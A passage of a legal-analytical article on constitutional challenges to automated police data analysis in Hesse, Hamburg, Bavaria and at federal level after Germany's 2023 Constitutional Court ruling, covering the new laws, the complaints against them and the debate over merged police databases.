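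The danger power remained in force in both states, but the Court had neither reviewed nor approved it. In Hesse, only a minority of analyses rested on this power, though these may have been the most intrusive ones. The ministry had told the judges that the police included telephone traffic data and other material from serious intrusions in an analysis only when averting a danger. The interim ban on such data therefore applied to the other power, under which, according to the ministry, the police did not use it anyway.

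### First reactions

The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), whose legal team Moini led, called the judgment a landmark ruling with nationwide impact and wrote that the Hamburg complaint had "significantly reduced the risk of innocent citizens being targeted by the police". The Hamburg police had no data analysis platform, so there the claim could only refer to a future risk. Elsewhere, whether the risk fell depended on how the states would write their next laws. In eco's *Police Software in Hessen and Hamburg* (2023), Klaus Landefeld, one of the Hesse complainants, said the decision showed how problematic state laws can be when they keep expanding powers.

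The detectives' association BDK read the same judgment as permission for automated analysis. In BDK's *Automatisierte Datenauswertung* (2023), its chairman Dirk Peglow emphasised that the Court had allowed it for preventing serious crime. He urged all the states to legislate as soon as possible, and said waiting was no longer a reason to make officers fight criminal and terrorist networks with the methods of 20 years ago. Two weeks later he repeated the appeal in a der kriminalist editorial, *Keine Palantire für die Polizei?* (2023), which also set out the interim conditions for Hesse.

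Both readings have a basis in the judgment. The Court's president, Stephan Harbarth, said that the states could now put such analysis on a constitutional footing. DW reported his statement under a headline that called the police's use of the technology "unlawful". Three months later, in *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023), the conference of Germany's data protection authorities (DSK) called on the intelligence services as well as the police to observe the constitutional requirements.

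According to the trade publication euro security, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, announced on the day of the judgment that he would study the ruling and then seek a legal basis in the state's police act for VeRA, the Bavarian police's analysis system.

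## New laws and new complaints, 2023 to 2026

Hesse had until 30 September 2023 to replace its prevention power. The state parliament passed a new §25a on 29 June, which took effect on 12 July. Bäuerle's *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (2026) describes a wave of such legislation at federal and state level after the judgment. Hamburg also revised its provision. The GFF commented on drafts from Saxony-Anhalt and Baden-Württemberg in 2025. It also filed two more complaints with the Constitutional Court, against Hesse in June 2024 and against Bavaria in July 2025. Neither complaint concerns Hamburg's new rule.

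### Hesse's second attempt

The stated aim of the Hessian bill was to keep hessenDATA in use. Singelnstein (2024), in *Verfassungsbeschwerde*, his second complaint against the state, explains that the new law divides the work into two steps. The police first merge data on a platform. They then analyse it, which the law defines as linking, preparing and evaluating the data or using it for statistics. There are now three grounds for an analysis:

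- averting a danger, as before;
- an identifiable danger that someone will commit an offence "of considerable significance", a term that the police act defines with a long list;
- preventing serious or particularly serious offences, without the old reference to the wiretap list.

Hesse also narrowed the data that the police may use. The law lists the permitted databases and excludes all data from bugged homes and hacked computers. For one of the three grounds, it also excludes telephone traffic data. According to its wording, the law also excludes case management data about "uninvolved" people. The police may not connect the platform to the internet, but officers can add material from online sources by hand. The system logs all searches, officers must give reasons for them, and the police's own data protection officer may carry out random checks.

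Several of these limits come directly from the 2023 judgment. Whether they go far enough matters most for the second and third grounds, because under the Court's test neither is acceptable if the interference is still serious. The second ground requires an identifiable danger but covers offences that need not threaten a particularly weighty interest, and the third lets the police act earlier.

Singelnstein argues that it is. He borrows Bäuerle's description of the changes, from a legal commentary on §25a, as a "wortreiche Scheinbeschränkung" (wordy sham restriction). He challenges all three grounds because he considers the oversight deficient for each, but he objects to the thresholds only for the second and third.

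One point of dispute is the law's exclusion of bystanders, which may rely on a distinction that police records do not contain. According to GFF's *Hesse pushes the boundaries of big data analysis*, the police did not design their case management systems to distinguish people who gave cause for police action from those who did not. The new version of the law also expressly allows the analysis of seized evidence, such as phones and laptops, which usually hold data about many people besides their owner. The GFF adds that even someone who asks the police what they have stored about them could later appear in an analysis.

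Hesse leaves many details to administrative regulations. These determine which officers may see which data, how the police categorise and label records, how access controls work and what officers must write when giving their reasons. The Court had allowed parliaments to delegate technical and organisational details. Singelnstein argues that Hesse has stretched this permission too far, and he asks the Court to clarify its limits because other states are likely to legislate too. The GFF objects that the police can change such rules quickly and without a public debate in parliament.

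This criticism is most convincing on labelling. It emerged at the 2022 hearing that the police did not label their data by origin. Singelnstein argues that the police act's general labelling duty does not cover the analysis, so much depends on a regulation that parliament did not write.

He also argues that the law does not exclude artificial intelligence, limit the methods of analysis or guard against discrimination. If he is right about artificial intelligence, the third ground is especially hard to defend, because the Court requires parliaments to rule out self-learning systems where the police may act before an identifiable danger exists. The legislature denied that the police would use hessenDATA to predict crime. The GFF points out that Palantir advertises its software as offering a view into the future, but this advertising is poor evidence of how the Hessian police use the software.

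Six activists, journalists and lawyers brought the complaint, among them Franz-Josef Hanke and Seda Başay-Yıldız from the first case. Simone Ruf coordinated it for the GFF. The Court has since served the complaint on the other parties but has not ruled on it.

### What Bavaria's law permits

According to GFF's *Black box Palantir*, Bavaria's police used Palantir's software for at least a year without a legal basis, and the state created one only after data protection officers objected. That provision, Art. 61a of the Bavarian police act (BayPAG), took effect on 1 August 2024. Moini filed the complaint against it on 22 July 2025, nine days before the one-year deadline, as the only counsel for all eight complainants. They include a criminal defence lawyer, activists and members of a support group for SpVgg Fürth football fans. The Chaos Computer Club supports the case.

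VeRA stands for "cross-system research and analysis platform" and is a version of Gotham. Moini (2025) writes in *Verfassungsbeschwerde* that the software links records from separate databases and displays the connections. Officers use these connections to form hypotheses, which they try to confirm or refute. Interior minister Joachim Herrmann told the state parliament that VeRA was comparable to hessenDATA and to DAR, the platform in North Rhine-Westphalia.

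Art. 61a contains three powers, with stricter limits on data where the grounds for an analysis are wider:

| | To protect listed weighty interests | To stop a series of offences | To protect further interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | At least an "impending danger" | Facts suggesting more offences of the same kind within a foreseeable time | A danger or an impending danger |
| Scope | Interests listed in the first paragraph | Particularly serious offences in §100b(2) of the Code of Criminal Procedure | A wider list, which includes protection against property offences |
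| Police databases | Any of the force's own automated systems | Only listed systems | Only listed systems |
| Data from bugged homes | Only for an urgent danger | Excluded | Excluded |
| Data from hacked computers, audio, video and some biometric data | Not excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

Under all three powers, only trained staff may use the software, and it may display only results that match the search terms. Officers must document why the legal conditions are met, and the system keeps a log. The law prohibits self-learning systems, certain fully automated decisions and automatic matching with the internet. As in Hesse, officers may still add data from social networks by hand.

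The power to stop a series of offences resembles the interim rule that the Court imposed on Hesse in 2023. But that rule also required a threat to life, limb or the security of the state, and Moini objects that the Bavarian list includes offences against mere property. The Court had said that its interim conditions did not predetermine later laws.

### Bavaria's defence and Moini's replies

In its explanatory memorandum, which Moini quotes at length, the state concedes that at least the power to protect weighty interests allows a serious interference and must meet the Court's strict conditions. But it argues that the restrictions on method bring the analysis closer to a simple comparison of data. It says software would save officers time on searches so they could concentrate on the actual analysis, and they would still have to evaluate the results with their own "mental abilities" and experience.

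The memorandum also argues that the software improves privacy, because officers see only the matching records instead of reading whole files, and so look at fewer people's data. This is a reasonable point about what officers see, but it does not answer the concern that the software can connect a person to a case in which no officer would have looked for them.

Much of Moini's reply concerns the difference between the memorandum and the law. The law allows the police to "merge" and "process" data to gain new knowledge, and in EU data protection law "processing" covers almost anything done with data. Bavaria already had a separate provision for simple comparisons, Art. 61, and a ban on automated decisions would make little sense if the new software could only compare records. Moini concludes that Art. 61a allows complex analysis, including searches for statistical anomalies. Since the Court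 judges a law by what it permits, restrictions that appear only in the memorandum should carry little weight.

Moini applies the same reasoning to the data. On 30 August 2022, the Bavarian case management system contained 38,659,637 entries for people, nearly three times the state's population, in 21,849,507 cases. Most of these people were witnesses, victims or others whom the police did not suspect of anything. He takes these figures from Thomas Petri, the state's data protection commissioner, who had warned parliament about the bill.

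The first power also allows the police to process "further" data related to the merged records. Bavaria understood this as a second step in which an officer adds information relevant to the investigation. Moini replies that the wording would also let the police connect whole outside databases for the duration of a case. The law leaves open whether they must delete manually added data once the case is over.

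His argument about purpose limitation is harder to answer. Bavarian law requires the police to label data from particularly intrusive measures, but Art. 61a does not refer to this duty, which the legislature has suspended until 25 May 2028. So even if the duty applied to VeRA, the police could run analyses for almost four years without the labels that the Court considers necessary in practice.

Moini welcomes the ban on self-learning systems but considers it too narrow, because it only stops software from learning while the police use it. A developer could still train a system, freeze it and deliver it to the police, who might understand its results no better than those of a system that keeps learning. Any bias in the training data would also remain. The Court had already warned that even software with fixed rules can be too complex to check. Moini acknowledges that the legal commentator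 Benamor disagrees with him about whether the law still allows predictive policing.

He cites Palantir's advertising and an outside assessment of Gotham to show that VeRA itself poses this risk. These sources reveal little about which functions Bavaria uses, but his legal argument does not depend on them, because it concerns what the police could introduce without a new law.

The ban on automated decisions also leaves a gap. It refers to Art. 11 of the EU directive on data protection in law enforcement, which concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. If the software identifies someone as a possible burglar and an officer orders surveillance after a brief look at the result, a human has made the decision. The ban may then not apply, even if the officer simply trusted the software.

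In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank's choice depends decisively on the score. Moini doubts that this ruling would help people in police cases, because officers have discretion and consider other information, so it would be hard to prove that the software's result was decisive.

The other main objection concerns the thresholds. In Moini's reading, an "impending danger" can exist when there are indications that someone is preparing an offence, even if the police do not know who is involved. That would fall short of an identifiable danger. Moini also argues that a decision by a state constitutional court does not make the Bavarian threshold constitutional. He repeats the objection to dynamic references from the first Hesse case and applies it to the list in §100b(2).

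### The claims that failed in 2023

The Court had dismissed much of the first two complaints because the complainants had not argued it in enough detail. Moini's complaint is about 158 pages long and covers those subjects again: the weight of the protected interests, purpose limitation, safeguards for complex software, and ways of learning about an analysis and contesting it. On the protected interests, he adds fallback arguments in case the Court considers the interference less serious or accepts an impending danger as sufficient.

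He explains why people are unlikely to find out about an analysis. The police have no duty to notify them, because the legislature assumed they would already have been notified when the police collected the data. Someone who asks for information may learn only what the source databases contain. Even a person who later discovers that the police watched them may never learn that VeRA prompted the surveillance. In May 2025, requests to the interior ministry and the state criminal police office did not establish whether internal rules for Art. 61a existed.

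Some of the complainants can prove that the police have stored data about them. Moini argues that they are therefore certain, not just likely, to be affected, since every power in Art. 61a covers the main crime records and the case management system. He also invokes the constitutional guarantee of effective legal protection and demands regular external checks while the software is in use, as well as rules against errors and discrimination. Because Palantir is a private US company and outsiders cannot inspect its source code, he also considers the protection against misuse and data leaks inadequate.

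More detail makes these claims harder to dismiss as unsubstantiated, but the Court could again decide only that the thresholds are too low and leave the rest open. The GFF lists the Bavarian and Hessian cases as pending, and Bäuerle still counted complaints against two of the new laws in September 2026.

### North Rhine-Westphalia and the federal bills

The GFF had filed a third complaint, against the police law of North Rhine-Westphalia, in October 2022, before the judgment on Hesse and Hamburg. The state extensively amended the law in late 2025, and in February 2026 the Court declined to hear the complaint and so did not decide whether the old version was constitutional. The police there are still allowed to use Gotham under the amended law, on which the Court has not ruled.

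Pressure for a federal platform had also been growing. The conservative CDU/CSU group in the Bundestag tabled a motion calling on the federal interior ministry to revise its decision on "Bundes-VeRA", a version of VeRA for federal authorities. The group presented this as a way to keep law enforcement able to operate. The GFF commented on the motion in April 2024. Later that year, the governing coalition included a data analysis power for the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) in its security package.

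By April 2026, the interior ministry had prepared new bills to strengthen digital investigative powers, and the justice ministry had prepared one to amend the Code of Criminal Procedure. Together they concern the BKA, the Federal Police and law enforcement agencies generally. The amendment to the Code is significant because the state laws cover preventing crime and averting danger, while the Code governs the investigation of past offences and had no comparable provision.

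Rohrbach (2026) argues in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* that the bills for the BKA and the Federal Police do nothing to stop officers from searching far more data than they need. She says the bills also leave open how to prevent discrimination, ensure human control and provide effective legal protection. Moini sees largely the same gaps in Bavaria. On 20 October 2026, a Bundestag notice on the government's answers about protecting the core of private life still described the federal powers as planned (*Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, 2026).

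### Is the merged database itself the problem?

Rohrbach's article belongs to a debate on the website Verfassungsblog in August and September 2026. Much of the litigation had focused on when the police may run an analysis. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, examines the permanent merging of police databases, which creates a new pool of information about suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders. He considers this a serious interference in its own right, even before anyone searches the data. The existing and planned laws set neither a threshold for including people's data nor a limit on how long it is kept, and he regards them as unconstitutional for that reason alone.

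Moini also points out that Bavaria's law does not clearly rule out a permanent pool. He cites the federal data protection commissioner, who used the term "super database" when she criticized the 2024 federal proposal. Bavaria's memorandum says that merging data does not extend the retention periods in the source systems, but Moini notes that the law itself does not say this. The memorandum's statement partly answers the objection about time limits, but it does not explain why a witness to an accident should be in the pool.

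In 2023 the Court treated the automatic loading of whole databases as one of several factors that make an analysis more intrusive, and a state could compensate for it with stricter limits elsewhere. If Botta is right that creating the pool of data needs its own justification, a high threshold for each search would no longer be enough, and the police might have to assemble the data again for each case.

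Bergemann and Kinz (2026) take a less radical approach in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*. They point out that the Court explained in detail how parliaments can make an analysis less severe, above all through their choice of data, and find it hard to understand why parliaments have made so little use of this. Hesse and Bavaria did exclude some of the most sensitive material, but Bavaria kept its huge case management system in all three powers. One likely reason parliaments have restricted the data so little is that the police value the software for revealing connections they did not expect.

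*Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* (Pfeffer 2026) concludes that analysis tools of this kind regularly count as high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, which imposes special duties on such systems without banning them. Bavaria cannot necessarily avoid these duties by prohibiting self-learning software. The Act says an AI system "may" adapt after deployment but doesn't require it to, and Moini argues that a version of VeRA that has stopped learning could still qualify. A high-risk classification would not settle whether Art. 61a is constitutional, and Pfeffer considers many of the constitutional limits unresolved.
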